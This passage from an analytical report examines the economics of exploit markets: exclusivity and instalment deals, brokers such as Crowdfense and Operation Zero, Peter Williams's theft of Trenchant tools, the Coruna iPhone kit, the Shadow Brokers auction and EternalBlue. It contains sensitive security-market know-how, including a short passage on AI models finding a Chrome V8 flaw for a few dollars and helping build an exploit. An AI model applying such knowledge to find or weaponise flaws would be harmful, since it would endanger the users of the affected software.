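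Hacking Team also tried to get exclusivity by hiring the person who found the flaws. In 2014 it signed a one-year contract with Eugene Ching, a researcher in Singapore, for about $60,000. The contract barred him from working for competitors for three years. Hacking Team later paid him a bonus of about $20,000 for a Windows exploit. The two payments together were less than VBI's reduced price for a single exclusive exploit. A company that hires a researcher can also inspect the work as it develops.

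### What instalments can and cannot do

Hacking Team normally tested an exploit before paying for it. Toropov allowed three days for testing the first exploit and let the company run the tests without him, although it had offered to fly him to Milan. VBI's proposed deal for a Windows exploit included two weeks of testing, after which Hacking Team would pay half of the $95,000 price immediately and 12.5% in each of the next four months. Netragard's contract split prices above $40,000 into payments of 50%, 25% and 25%, and reduced what the buyer owed if a patch appeared before the last payment. For cheaper exploits, the contract required full payment after a month.

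This arrangement mainly eases the inspection problem. The buyer can check that the exploit works before paying, and does not pay the full price for one that soon stops working. Hacking Team had reason to be careful, because it appears to have bought a fake Microsoft Office exploit from another supplier. But sellers had to trust Hacking Team not to test an exploit, keep it and refuse to pay. Toropov wanted full payment up front, with a free replacement if a patch came within two months, but Hacking Team was reluctant to give up the instalments. When a patch made the exploit Hacking Team bought in April 2015 useless, he supplied another for free.

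Instalments do less to solve the commitment problem. Suppose VBI had completed the exclusive Windows sale, received the first $47,500 and then secretly sold the exploit to someone else for $76,000 on the same terms. If the extra user raised the chance of an early patch by 20 percentage points, VBI would lose on average at most $9,500 of the first buyer's remaining payments, far less than the second buyer's first payment of $38,000. Selling to dozens of careless users would be riskier, so instalments discourage a seller from reselling an exploit widely but not from making one secret extra sale.

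The payments also end too soon. VBI's would have ended after four months, while the first Flash exploit from Toropov kept working for about 17 months.

Staged payment discourages sellers from destroying their old exploits to create demand for new ones, because a seller who is still owed instalments on an exploit has a reason to keep it working. Hacking Team's chief technology officer accused VUPEN of deliberately exposing flaws after a set period to stimulate the market, which could have ruined its customers' operations. Tsyrklevich presumed that VUPEN had not sold these flaws.

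Resale is still a problem. If Hacking Team had passed an exploit to another company, and that company's attacks had led to a patch, Toropov would have lost the remaining payments because of Hacking Team's own resale. A seller also can't tell from a patch who was responsible, because the software's maker may have found the flaw itself, or an honest buyer may have used the exploit too often.

An anonymous thief could accept the same terms, because a buyer can stop paying without going to court. But the arrangement depends on a patch to show publicly that the exploit has lost its value. When another buyer gets a copy of a stolen car design or customer database, usually nothing public shows it.

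### Exclusive brokers and subscriptions

Brokers often want exclusive rights from the researchers who supply them. Fortune (2016) reported that Exodus Intelligence offered researchers high prices and a possible quarterly bonus for silence, to encourage them to share their findings with it alone. The written terms of the security company Wordfence's bug bounty programme give the company an exclusive and permanent licence to any submission it pays for.

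A broker that has bought exclusive rights can still sell the exploit to several customers. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, buys zero-days and sells them to a group of institutional clients, according to TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*. *Shaping the future 0-day market*, by Crowdfense's Zapparoli Manzoni, lists exclusivity as a factor in assessing an exploit's risk. It also reports that of 125 high-grade exploits the company handled in 2019, 93% were still unknown to the software's makers after ten months and 89% were still for sale. Exclusive sales can therefore have taken at most 11% off the market, and the others may have had several buyers or none.

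Subscribers pay for a steady supply of exploits and do not expect to be the only holders. Hacking Team bought a pack of exploits from DSquare Security in 2009 but found that it was designed for companies testing their own defences. Hacking Team also claimed to know that VUPEN gave a competitor, Gamma International, access to a constantly restocked set of zero-days. If an exploit in such a set stops working, the supplier can replace it.

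Sharing is easier still when customers want protection. The Zero Day Initiative, TrendAI's bug bounty programme, buys flaws and reports them to the software's makers. Meanwhile, TrendAI can give its customers, who are independent buyers, filters that block attacks on those flaws. According to the Zero Day Initiative's *Frequently asked questions*, the programme describes these filters only in very general terms, which limits what an attacker can learn from them.

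Crowdfense now serves this kind of demand too. In 2026 NDAY Security announced that its platform for testing companies' defences would include a Crowdfense feed of N-days, flaws that are already public. Nobody can have exclusive knowledge of a public flaw, so Crowdfense gives up no exclusivity premium by supplying the feed to many companies.

### Advertised prices in 2025 and 2026

According to TrendAI, Crowdfense was advertising $5 million to $7 million in April 2026 for a set of exploits that could take over an iPhone without any action by its owner. It was advertising $5 million for a similar attack on an Android phone and $100,000 for a flaw that let an attacker run code on a Cisco or Fortinet device, such as a company firewall. The top phone prize at Pwn2Own, the Zero Day Initiative's hacking contest, was $250,000. TrendAI says that brokers like Crowdfense pay more because the flaw stays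 secret and usable as a weapon. But several governments can have an exploit that the software's maker doesn't know about, so the price difference does not measure how much extra buyers pay for exclusivity. The phone attacks bought by brokers and those shown at the contest may also differ in difficulty.

The highest offers are larger still. Red Hot Cyber's *$20 million in zero-day exploits from broker Advanced Security Solutions* (2025) reported that this new broker, also in the United Arab Emirates, was offering up to $20 million for the ability to hack any smartphone by text message. An expert quoted by CPO Magazine called the top of an advertised range of $200,000 to $20 million irrationally high for a full set of phone exploits.

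An exploit broker may pay less than its advertised maximum, and the advertisement may not even be a firm offer. Fortune (2015) reported that when the broker Zerodium promised $1 million for an iPhone exploit in 2015, its terms let it decline to make an offer for any reason or none. Crowdfense reported that out of every 100 submissions, it approved about 15 and delivered 10, and no more than 5 were used in the field.

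Public lists can also be too low. SecurityWeek reported that the head of Operation Zero, a Russian broker that has bought stolen exploits, said Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably offering more than their outdated lists suggested. That is a competitor's opinion, but it is plausible because buyers and sellers negotiate in private. Crowdfense's list, as TrendAI reproduces it, also doesn't give separate prices for exclusive and non-exclusive sales. VBI's two prices for one Firefox exploit are better evidence of what a seller thought exclusivity was worth, even though they are more than a decade old.

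### When someone else finds the same flaw

A buyer can lose exclusivity even if the seller keeps every promise, because someone else may discover the flaw independently. In October 2013 Rosario Valotta, a researcher whom Hacking Team paid €3,500 a month, found a way to crash Firefox. The company spent months trying to turn the crash into a working exploit and failed. VUPEN then used the same flaw to win at Pwn2Own in 2014.

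AI has made such rediscovery much cheaper. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes testing publicly available models on a critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The flaw was not in their training data. No model could find it in May 2026, but one found it for $43 in July, and another test in September cost about $4. Turning flaws into a complete attack still takes more work. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026), the security company XBOW needed six days to build a Chrome exploit from three flaws with the help of AI. Google has since fixed all three.

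*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the number of flaws made public each month doubled in 2026. A buyer who expects others to find a flaw within weeks has little reason to pay three times the normal price for exclusivity. Paying in instalments becomes more attractive, because it limits what the buyer loses when the exploit stops working. The risk that someone else finds the same thing is greater for exploits than for most stolen files, since anyone can search Chrome for the flaw an exploit uses, but nobody can reconstruct a company's customer database by studying its public software.

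## Stolen exploits sold to Operation Zero and sold again

The buyer of a stolen exploit is never its only holder, because the company that developed it still has the original. Operation Zero, an exploit broker in St Petersburg, bought at least eight stolen exploit components between 2022 and 2025. The seller, Peter Williams, had copied them from his employer, Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Court papers in his case include prices and payment terms, which rarely become public for stolen exploits, and some evidence of who later had the copies.

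Williams, an Australian, worked for his country's signals intelligence agency. By 2016 he had moved to a company that later became part of Trenchant, which sells exploits only to the US government and selected allies. The U.S. Department of Justice's charging document, *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025), lists seven trade secrets he stole between April 2022 and June 2025 and an eighth he copied and passed on between June and August 2025. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and on 24 February 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

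Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) gives the most detailed account of the sales, drawing on the Statement of Offense that the court published after the plea. Williams copied the tools to a portable drive from a network with no internet connection. Nothing was missing afterwards, and Trenchant learned of the leak only in October 2024, thirty months after the first sale, when some of its code turned up with a foreign broker. Williams became general manager that month and oversaw the internal investigation, which found no break-in.

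### What the contracts offered

Williams signed a separate contract for each tool under the name John Taylor, and Operation Zero paid in cryptocurrency. The first contract, in April 2022, was for about $240,000, with further payments once the broker confirmed that the exploit worked and whenever Williams updated it. In December 2023 he agreed to sell another tool for $2 million, in line with a reward that Operation Zero had advertised that September. His last known sale, in June 2025, was for $500,000. The broker was to pay $300,000 upfront and the rest in two payments of $100,000, the second in September.

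These terms resemble Hacking Team's instalments, but Operation Zero also agreed to pay for support. In one case, Williams promised at least three months of it at $10,000 a month. If a software update breaks the exploit, the direct customer gets a repaired version, while someone who bought a copy from that customer may have to repair it alone. A thief who can keep a tool working can therefore go on earning from it after resale has driven down the price of the file. The advantage was probably small here, because three months of support came to $30,000, only an eighth of the price of the first tool, and Operation Zero could pass the updates on to its own customers.

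Prosecutors described the prices and support in these contracts but mentioned no promise of exclusivity. Williams could not have kept such a promise. It is unclear whether Operation Zero knew who John Taylor was. If it took him for an independent researcher, it may have thought it was buying something nobody else had.

### Four sums that measure different things

| Sum | Amount | What it covers |
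|---|---|---|
| Contract total | About $4 million | The most Williams could earn from all eight tools, including later payments |
| Money received | About $1.3 million | Payments before the FBI caught him |
| Estimated loss | About $35 million | Williams's own estimate for two of the tools |
| Restitution | $11.3 million | What the court ordered him to pay in compensation |

*Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, is the source of the first two figures. If $1.3 million is all that Williams received, Operation Zero cannot have paid the $2 million contract in full. Presumably $300,000 came from the June 2025 sale, which leaves about $1 million for seven tools with contracts worth about $3.5 million.

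The reason for the shortfall is not public. Some exploits may have stopped working, which would have ended the payments for them, and the FBI confronted Williams before the last instalment for the eighth tool was due. The broker may also have refused to pay, because a thief using a false name would have struggled to sue. Williams may also have received more. Zero Day notes that the court papers mention only initial payments of more than $1.3 million, and the Treasury wrote of "millions of dollars paid".

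The $35 million figure is much less reliable than its frequent repetition suggests. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams admitted causing his employer a loss of that size. But Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that he gave the figure to FBI agents as an estimate for only two of the tools, called Item 1 and Item 3 in the court papers. Officials also described the figure inconsistently. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, the US attorney calls it the company's loss, while an FBI official treats it as the value of the stolen secrets.

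Prosecutors asked for $35 million in restitution. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that Williams's lawyer objected that the government had supplied only a summary of the losses, a day before the sentencing. The court later cancelled a closed hearing on the damage and ordered Williams to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million, which Zero Day reports was in addition to $1.3 million under his plea agreement. The companies' evidence is sealed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the $10 million reflects lost sales, the cost of replacing the tools or a compromise.

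Even so, Trenchant's loss was probably far larger than the price Williams was promised. The contracts for the $2 million and $500,000 tools made up $2.5 million of the $4 million total, so he was promised at most about $1.5 million for items 1 and 3. That is less than 5% of his estimate of what their theft cost Trenchant.

Part of the difference is that Trenchant could sell a tool to several allied agencies, while Williams had one buyer, which had to risk trusting an anonymous seller and leave room for a profit. Trenchant's customers were also paying for control over who else used the tool. Uren (2025) writes in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* that the National Security Agency does not want even other American agencies to risk its tools on short operations. Once a foreign broker has a copy, Trenchant can no longer offer that control, so the tool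 can lose much of its value to the company even though the company still has the file.

Trenchant had tens of millions of dollars at stake, so it might have paid more to prevent the sales than Operation Zero paid for the tools, like the fearful buyers in Jehiel and colleagues' auction model. But Williams would have had to approach his own employer, where few people had his level of access, and Trenchant would have had no reason to believe he hadn't kept a copy.

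### Who had the tools next

Williams's guilty plea establishes that he sold the tools to a buyer in Russia. The charging document does not name the buyer, but the Treasury identified it as Operation Zero in February 2026. There is less evidence about who obtained the tools after that.

Williams told the FBI that he had recognised code he wrote and sold to the Russian firm Operation Zero being "utilized" by a South Korean broker. He still sold the firm at least one more tool afterwards. His admission is good evidence that the broker had some of the code, because a programmer is well placed to recognise his own work. The simplest explanation for how the code got there is that Operation Zero sold it, but one of its customers could have done so, or someone could have copied it from an attack. In October 2024, Trenchant confirmed that a broker outside the United States was selling a component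 of one of its products. This may have been the South Korean broker, but the published accounts do not say so.

In a press release that digicat reposted as *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network*, the Treasury said that Operation Zero had sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user". It did not name the user, and no court has tested the claim. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) writes more broadly of alleged resale to third parties, including foreign customers.

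The Russian government is an obvious possible buyer because Operation Zero advertises it as a customer. Prosecutors said that foreign hackers had "likely used" the exploits against numerous victims. Neither the advertising nor the prosecutors' statement shows that a Russian agency received any of the eight tools. Williams's lawyer argued that the broker also had commercial customers, and that prosecutors had no evidence that Williams knew or intended that the broker would sell his tools to any foreign government.

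Operation Zero says it sells only to customers outside NATO countries. This resembles a promise of exclusivity to a group of buyers, and resale undermines it in the same way. South Korea is not in NATO, so a sale to a broker there would have complied with the policy. That broker could then have resold the code to anyone, including a customer in a NATO country.

Williams seems to have lost little income from resale, because he had only one known buyer and so few later sales to lose. Exposure hurt him more. He had removed details that pointed to himself or Trenchant before sending the code, but the investigation began because a foreign broker had it. A thief who wants to stay hidden therefore has a reason to prefer a buyer who keeps the file private, even at a lower price. Exploit brokers are a poor choice for such a thief because they make their money by reselling what they buy.

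Williams delivered the last tool days before a voluntary interview with the FBI on 2 July 2025. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, he continued dealing with the broker after the interview. On 6 August, agents showed him his contracts and payment receipts, and he confessed.

### One iPhone kit, three groups

An attack on iPhones provides better evidence of exploits passing between several holders. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits for versions of Apple's iOS released between September 2019 and December 2023. The exploits form five complete chains, each of which combines several flaws to take over a phone that visits a malicious web page.

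Google first captured parts of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of an unnamed surveillance company used it against selected targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid the same code in hacked Ukrainian websites and delivered it only to chosen iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, a group operating from China was using the kit for profit. It built a very large number of fake websites, mostly about finance, that attacked visitors' iPhones regardless of location and searched them for cryptocurrency wallets.

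Google found identical code and matching exploits, which is strong evidence that all three groups had the same kit. It said that how the kit spread between them was unclear, but thought the spread pointed to an active market in "second hand" zero-day exploits. A group could also have copied an exploit from an attack, much as Google did. That is less likely for the last group, which once used a debug version, a developer's test copy with the internal code names still readable. A copy captured from an ordinary attack would not have contained those names. This suggests that the group got the kit, directly or indirectly, from someone with the developer's files, though the files could have been stolen again instead of sold.

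Apple had patched the flaw behind the kit's newest browser exploit in January 2024, so when Google found the kit in February 2025, that exploit could work only on phones without the update. Such an exploit may be useless to an intelligence service that needs to enter one official's phone if the official installs updates, but a thief who wants anyone's cryptocurrency can still find plenty of phones that haven't been updated.

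The three groups also seem to have cared less and less about secrecy. The first two chose their victims, while the last attacked at random and was almost certain to attract attention. A criminal group like this loses only some potential victims when someone else has the same exploit, and there may be enough for both. An exploit can therefore go first to buyers who would pay for exclusivity and later to buyers who hardly need it. An early buyer with little further use for the exploit then has a reason to resell it, because they lose little by letting others have it.

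A patch doesn't remove all of a copy's value, either. Google warns that several groups now have advanced attack techniques that they can adapt to newly discovered flaws. Someone who buys an old kit from a broker can therefore also learn from it how to build a new one.

AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (November 2026) reports a similar shift from governments to criminals. It says criminal attacks now make up most detections of sophisticated iPhone spyware, which was once reserved for government surveillance. Detections may overstate the share of holders who are criminals, since an attack on thousands of people is much easier to detect than one on a single official.

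### The reported link to Trenchant

Google did not say who developed Coruna, but it noted that the exploits came with extensive documentation in native English. The link to Trenchant rests mainly on two former L3Harris employees, who told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of the kit. Both knew the company's iPhone tools, so their account is worth taking seriously, but they spoke anonymously. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes the TechCrunch report.

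The technical evidence is compatible with their account but doesn't confirm it. The phone security company iVerify found similarities between Coruna and earlier tools from groups affiliated with the US government, according to The Hacker News (2026). Kaspersky (2026) concluded that Coruna was an updated version of software used in Operation Triangulation, a campaign to spy on iPhones that it discovered in 2023. Coruna has five kernel exploits, which attack the core of the phone's operating system. Kaspersky found that one was a newer version of an exploit from that campaign and that the other four shared its underlying code, although two of them dated from after the campaign's discovery. This makes it unlikely that someone assembled the kit from unrelated public pieces. Kaspersky's comparison shows that the kernel exploits had a common author but doesn't identify that author.

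Even if Trenchant wrote Coruna, Williams may not have leaked it. Prosecutors have never said what the eight tools attacked. The dates would fit, since Williams was selling tools to Operation Zero before and after the release of the last iPhone software that the kit could attack. The $2 million sale also followed an announcement of higher prices for phone exploits, and a suspected Russian group used the kit. But the first user Google saw was a surveillance company's customer, and nobody has publicly traced a copy from Williams to that company. Another employee or a government customer could have lost the kit.

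### What the sanctions can reach

On the day of Williams's sentencing, the Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and five associated people and companies. The five included Advance Security Solutions, apparently the broker behind the $20 million offer for smartphone exploits, and Oleg Kucherov, who had worked with Operation Zero and whom the Treasury suspects of belonging to the Trickbot cybercrime gang.

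The State Department separately sanctioned Zelenyuk, Operation Zero and a related company in the United Arab Emirates under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. This was the first use of the law, which dates from January 2023. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the act requires sanctions on foreigners if the president determines that they knowingly took part in or benefited from a major theft of American trade secrets, and that the theft is likely to threaten national security or has already contributed to such a threat. The government can therefore punish a buyer abroad without first taking it to an American court.

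The sanctions freeze the targets' property within US jurisdiction and generally forbid Americans to do business with them. They also cover any company in which the targets together own at least half. The Treasury can impose civil penalties even on people who break the rules unknowingly. Banks and other financial firms risk sanctions themselves if they handle the money.

For Operation Zero, this makes it harder to pay sellers and collect from customers. An American researcher who sells it a flaw he found himself now risks a penalty, even if he stole nothing, and cautious researchers elsewhere may also stay away. The broker may have to pay the remaining sellers more, or accept less from customers who know it has fewer other buyers. Someone like Williams is harder to deter this way, because stealing the tools already exposed him to years in prison. He also used several cryptocurrency accounts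 and an exchange that generally did not ask customers for identification.

The sanctions may make future resale less profitable, but they do not retrieve or delete the files that Operation Zero has already sold. The Treasury did not identify the user it said had received the stolen tools. Buyers who already have copies may gain if the sanctions stop the broker from supplying their competitors.

A patch can devalue every copy of a stolen exploit. Coruna, for example, does not work on the latest version of iOS, no matter who has it. When Trenchant or the FBI learns that an exploit has leaked, either could warn the software's maker so it can write a patch. But the patch would also disable the exploit for the governments that had paid for it.

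## The Shadow Brokers' failed auction of NSA tools

The US National Security Agency (NSA) faced this choice in early 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers was publicly offering to sell the agency's hacking tools. The group first appeared in August 2016. Over about a year it tried an auction, crowdfunding, a price list and a monthly subscription, and it gave away much of what it had failed to sell.

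Nobody has publicly established who the group was or how it got the tools. Motherboard's *'Shadow Brokers' Whine That Nobody Is Buying Their Hacked NSA Files* cites a Reuters report that NSA operatives had mistakenly left the tools on a remote server, where Russian hackers found them. Investigators suspected Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, but the group kept posting messages signed with its cryptographic key after his arrest that August.

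### An auction in which the losers paid too

On 13 August 2016 the group posted two encrypted files, giving out the password to one as a free sample and offering the other for sale. In *NSA and the No Good, Very Bad Monday*, Weaver (2016) found what appeared to be eight exploits for firewalls and similar devices in the sample. Weaver thought the material was almost certainly authentic, although nothing in it seemed newer than 2013.

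Bidders had to send bitcoin to a single public address. The auction had no closing date, so whoever had sent the most when the group decided to stop would get the second password, and everyone else would lose their money. WGBH's *Shadow Brokers Claim to Have Hacked the NSA's Hackers* (2016) quotes the group's rule: "Sorry lose bidding war lose bitcoin and files." The group did not say what was in the file.

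According to IT-Online's *Hacker group wants ransom for NSA files* (2016), the Shadow Brokers promised to release the files only to the winner. But they also offered a "consolation prize" of making more of their files public if the bids added up to 1 million bitcoin, then worth more than $500 million. Sophos (2016) took this to include the auctioned files, in which case the winner could have lost exclusivity if the losers bid enough.

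Economists call a sale like this an all-pay auction, and in theory it can raise as much as an ordinary one. If ten bidders each value a file at $1 million and know that the highest bid will win, they should bid about $100,000 each on average, or $1 million in total. But they also have to know when the bidding will end. The Shadow Brokers could have accepted a bid of $100,000 and then waited indefinitely for a larger one.

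Three days after the first post, Sophos counted about 1.6 bitcoin at the address, including a single payment of 1.5 bitcoin (about $850). An expert quoted in ZDNet's *Seized Silk Road wallet payments in Shadow Brokers exploit auction come under scrutiny* said some of the smaller payments were probably spam. By 1 October the total was 1.76 bitcoin, or about $1,082. The group complained that people wanted its free files but not the auction, and said it wanted $1 million.

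### From crowdfunding to free release

| Start | Offer | Asking price | Known takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Auction of the locked file | Highest bid | 1.76 bitcoin by 1 October |
| October 2016 | Password for everyone | 10,000 bitcoin ($6.4 million) | About 8.7 bitcoin more at the same address by May 2017 |
| December 2016 | Separate tools | 1 to 100 bitcoin each ($780 to $78,000), or 1,000 for all | None |
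| January 2017 | Windows tools | 10 to 250 bitcoin each, or 750 for all (over $600,000) | None |
| April 2017 | Locked file and Windows tools | Free | None |
| June 2017 | Monthly subscription | 100 Zcash (about $23,000) or 500 Monero | At least 500 Monero (about $22,000) |

On 15 October the group called off the auction and offered to publish the password once it had received 10,000 bitcoin. Buyers no longer had to trust a promise of exclusivity, but they also had little reason left to pay. Attackers would not want to fund a release that helped software makers fix the flaws, and anyone else could wait for others to contribute. The offer also set no fixed share for each buyer, unlike theoretical schemes for payment before release. *Shadow Brokers Back From The Shadows (December 19 Update)* (Goddijn, 2016) put the total received at 2.006 bitcoin in 69 payments.

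CyberScoop's *Someone bid $9,000 worth of bitcoin for supposed NSA exploits* (2017) reported that on 4 January 2017 someone sent about $9,000 in bitcoin to the auction's bitcoin address, the largest payment it had received. The sender's purpose is unclear. When the group apparently moved the money in May, the address held 10.5 bitcoin, worth about $24,000 according to Motherboard's *Follow the Bitcoin From the Shadow Brokers NSA Hacking Tool Auction* (2017). Much of that value came from bitcoin's rising price, since the payments had been worth only about $10,000 when sent.

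In December 2016 the group also offered the tools separately on a website, with a price for each, screenshots and some related files. According to Motherboard, a buyer would email the name of a tool, receive a bitcoin address, pay, and then get a link and a password. The group could have given each buyer a different address, so outsiders cannot rule out sales that never became public.

On 8 January the group added Windows tools, including what it described as a zero-day for SMB, the protocol that Windows computers use to share files. It priced the zero-day at 250 bitcoin, or about $228,000 according to Dark Reading's *Shadow Brokers Offers Database of Windows Exploits for Sale*. Four days later it announced its retirement. In its farewell message, SecurityWeek's *Shadow Brokers “Retire” Awaiting Offer of 10,000 Bitcoins for Cache of Exploits* reported, the group blamed high risk and low income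 and described the free releases as marketing. It offered to come back for 10,000 bitcoin.

Nobody paid that, but the group came back anyway. On 8 April it published the password to the auction file in a post objecting to an American missile strike on a Syrian airfield. On 14 April it released a set of Windows tools for free. emptywheel's *The Shadow Brokers Vulnerability Equities Process* (2017) found that these included the tools offered for sale in January, with the same version numbers.

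### A subscription to unnamed goods

The group then advertised a monthly subscription, which it compared to a wine club. Subscribers would pay in June 2017 and receive that month's files in July. The group said it had not decided what the files would be when asked, according to Gigamon's *The Shadow Brokers Are at It Again This Morning!* (2017). The group also said it had set a high price to keep the service exclusive, although anyone who paid could join.

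Subscribers could pay in Zcash or Monero, which are designed to hide payments better than bitcoin does. But the group told Monero users to put their email address in a field that anyone could read. The pseudonymous analyst wh1sks searched the month's transactions and found three addresses that probably belonged to subscribers (*TheShadowBrokers may have received up to 1500 Monero*, 2017). If each had paid in full, the group received 1,500 Monero. Its income in Zcash is unknown. The analyst pointed out that a potential buyer would have a good reason to run the same search, to learn how many others were getting the same exploits.

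One subscriber later complained publicly about receiving a single tool that worked only on a computer someone had already hacked. To answer sceptics, the subscriber released a secret key proving a payment of 500 Monero, as wh1sks's *Cryptographic proof that one of TheShadowBrokers' Monthly Dump Service customers left them negative feedback* (2017) explains. The group still claimed to have "many many subscribers" and doubled the price for July, SecurityWeek reported. By September it was asking as much as 16,000 Zcash, or about $3.9 million, according to GranetMan and Paganini (2017). It also published the manual for one NSA tool to reassure would-be subscribers, according to BetaNews' *TheShadowBrokers group returns with NSA UNITEDRAKE hacking malware and promises more leaks* (2017).

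### Why so few people paid

Distrust of the seller is an obvious explanation for the weak bidding. The group's answer to why anyone should trust it began "No trust, risk". Escrow could have protected bidders from paying for a useless password, and in October the group listed its lack of escrow among the questions people were asking. The subscription also suggests that trust mattered. By June 2017 the free releases had shown that the group had valuable NSA tools, and at least one stranger was willing to send it about $22,000 for goods it had not named. But the subscription also had a fixed price, a delivery date and more private forms of payment, so greater trust may not explain the whole difference.

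Buyers also had no way to inspect the locked file, the problem behind Arrow's disclosure paradox. The free sample showed that the group had real NSA material, but the rest could have been worse. After the password came out, Malwarebytes' *ShadowBrokers fails to collect 1M bitcoins* found many old and publicly known exploits in the file and little to justify 1 million bitcoin. The low bids therefore reflected a reasonable guess about the file's value. The Windows tools were much better, but buyers had little more than screenshots to judge them by.

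Fear of investigators probably kept some buyers away. Weaver compared the auction to a criminal asking for marked banknotes, because anyone can follow bitcoin from one address to the next. MalwareTech's *No the FBI Are Not Sending Bitcoins to the Shadowbrokers* (2016) pointed out that the FBI could watch the payments without placing a bid. Lawful buyers had worries too. Some security experts tried to raise money for a subscription so they could study the tools, but cancelled the plan after serious objections from colleagues, according to IBTimes UK's *Shadow Brokers have allegedly already made nearly $90,000 from their monthly hacking tool dumps*. Fear is a weaker explanation for why foreign intelligence services stayed away, since their staff have less to fear from American police.

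Bidders also had good reasons to doubt exclusivity. The NSA still had the originals. Fortune (2016) reported that WikiLeaks said it had already obtained the archive of NSA tools, though it may have meant only the free part. If the tools had been on an abandoned server, other hackers could have found them there. But doubts about exclusivity alone cannot explain bids close to zero. A buyer who expects others to have the file should still pay what a shared copy is worth, and the cheapest tools on the December list cost $780.

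The group kept giving files away to attract buyers, but this gave buyers a stronger reason not to pay, because they could expect a free copy if they waited. Someone who paid 750 bitcoin for the Windows tools on 8 January would have had them for 96 days before everyone else got them for free, which works out to more than $6,000 a day.

Even those 96 days would have been worth less than they seemed, because the NSA could tell from the January list which tools it had lost. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2017) wrote in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* that the agency warned Microsoft in advance. Microsoft released a patch for several of the flaws on 14 March, nine weeks after the sale began. Advertising a stolen exploit to buyers can therefore also alert the organisation it was stolen from, which knows how the exploit works and can help get the flaw patched.

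### Whether the sale was real

These explanations all assume that the group wanted to sell. Weaver called the public auction nonsense and suspected Russia of staging it during its dispute with the United States over election interference. Schneier also argued that a state was more likely to be responsible than ordinary criminals. A state that wanted to embarrass the NSA could have used the auction to get attention, whatever the bids. The secret contents, the missing end date and the target of 1 million bitcoin all fit this explanation. A message from May 2017 also fits, since emptywheel's *Shadow Brokers All Your Bases Belong to Us* (2017) describes it as a taunt aimed at the NSA's hackers. The free release in April is perhaps the best evidence, because a seller who needed money could have kept cutting the price of the Windows tools.

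There is also evidence that the group wanted money. It changed its sales method several times, priced its tools individually, and delivered something to at least one subscriber. Infosecurity Magazine's *'It Always Being About Bitcoins'* quotes its farewell message as saying that, despite other theories, money had always been the point. That statement is weak evidence on its own, because a government agency posing as criminals would have said the same. Schneier at first dismissed the auction as "PR nonsense" and thought the locked file was probably junk. After the group released the password, he wrote in *Shadow Brokers Releases the Rest of Their NSA Hacking Tools* (2017), "I was wrong". The group did have real files, but that doesn't prove it wanted to sell them.

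The group's motives may have changed over the year, or its members may have disagreed. If the auction was a pretence, nobody expected a serious buyer to accept its terms, so the 1.76 bitcoin it received is almost no evidence of what the tools could have fetched in a private sale. The June subscription is somewhat better evidence that a market existed, but one confirmed customer is not enough to estimate a price.

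### What EternalBlue did for free

The Windows tools released on 14 April included EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in SMB. It may have been the SMB zero-day that the group had priced at 250 bitcoin in January, though nobody has shown this. On 12 May, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread between Windows computers without any action by their owners. It infected more than 300,000 computers, and estimates of the losses run as high as $4 billion. On 27 June, the NotPetya attack also used EternalBlue, hitting Ukraine first and then companies in other countries.

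Microsoft's patch was already two months old when WannaCry began. When the Shadow Brokers released the tools, Talos, Cisco's security research group, noted that Microsoft had patched most of the flaws. But EternalBlue, like the iPhone exploits in the Coruna kit, still worked on the many devices whose owners had not installed the update.

The sale price of an exploit depends on what a buyer can gain from it, which can be far less than what the victims lose. The WannaCry attackers demanded $300 to $600 per computer. If victims had paid $600 for each of 300,000 computers, the attackers would have collected $180 million, less than a twentieth of the highest estimate of the damage. Most of the loss came from stopped work and repairs, which earned the attackers nothing.

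As more people get copies of a stolen tool, its price also falls and the harm it can do grows. Once anyone could download EternalBlue, nobody had a reason to pay for it, and every criminal group and government that had been unable or unwilling to buy it could use it. An intelligence service that had bought it exclusively in January would have had reason to use it sparingly to avoid revealing the flaw. It could still have done serious damage to the people it spied on, but would have been unlikely to release a worm that infected hospitals and factories at random.

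## AI and software source code offered to a single buyer in 2026

The Shadow Brokers gave away their tools after failing to sell them. In May 2026 the criminal group TeamPCP offered about 450 repositories from the French AI company Mistral for $25,000. A repository is a folder in which programmers keep a project's code and its history. TeamPCP promised to sell to only one buyer and said it would publish everything for free if nobody bought within a week.

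The group asked for at most $25,000, or about $56 per repository. *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* (Apostol, 2026) lists the price as "$25,000 BIN", short for "buy it now", which means an offer at that price ends the bidding at once. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the group called the price negotiable and asked others to offer what they thought reasonable. It also invited Mistral to buy the files, which would in effect have been a payment for deletion.

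Buyers had little to judge the files by. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* reported that the listing had no downloadable samples, only the names of two dozen archives, such as "mistral-inference-internal" and "pfizer-rfp-2025". TeamPCP told buyers to check its identity against its earlier attacks, which could show who was selling but not what the files contained.

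### Code without the model

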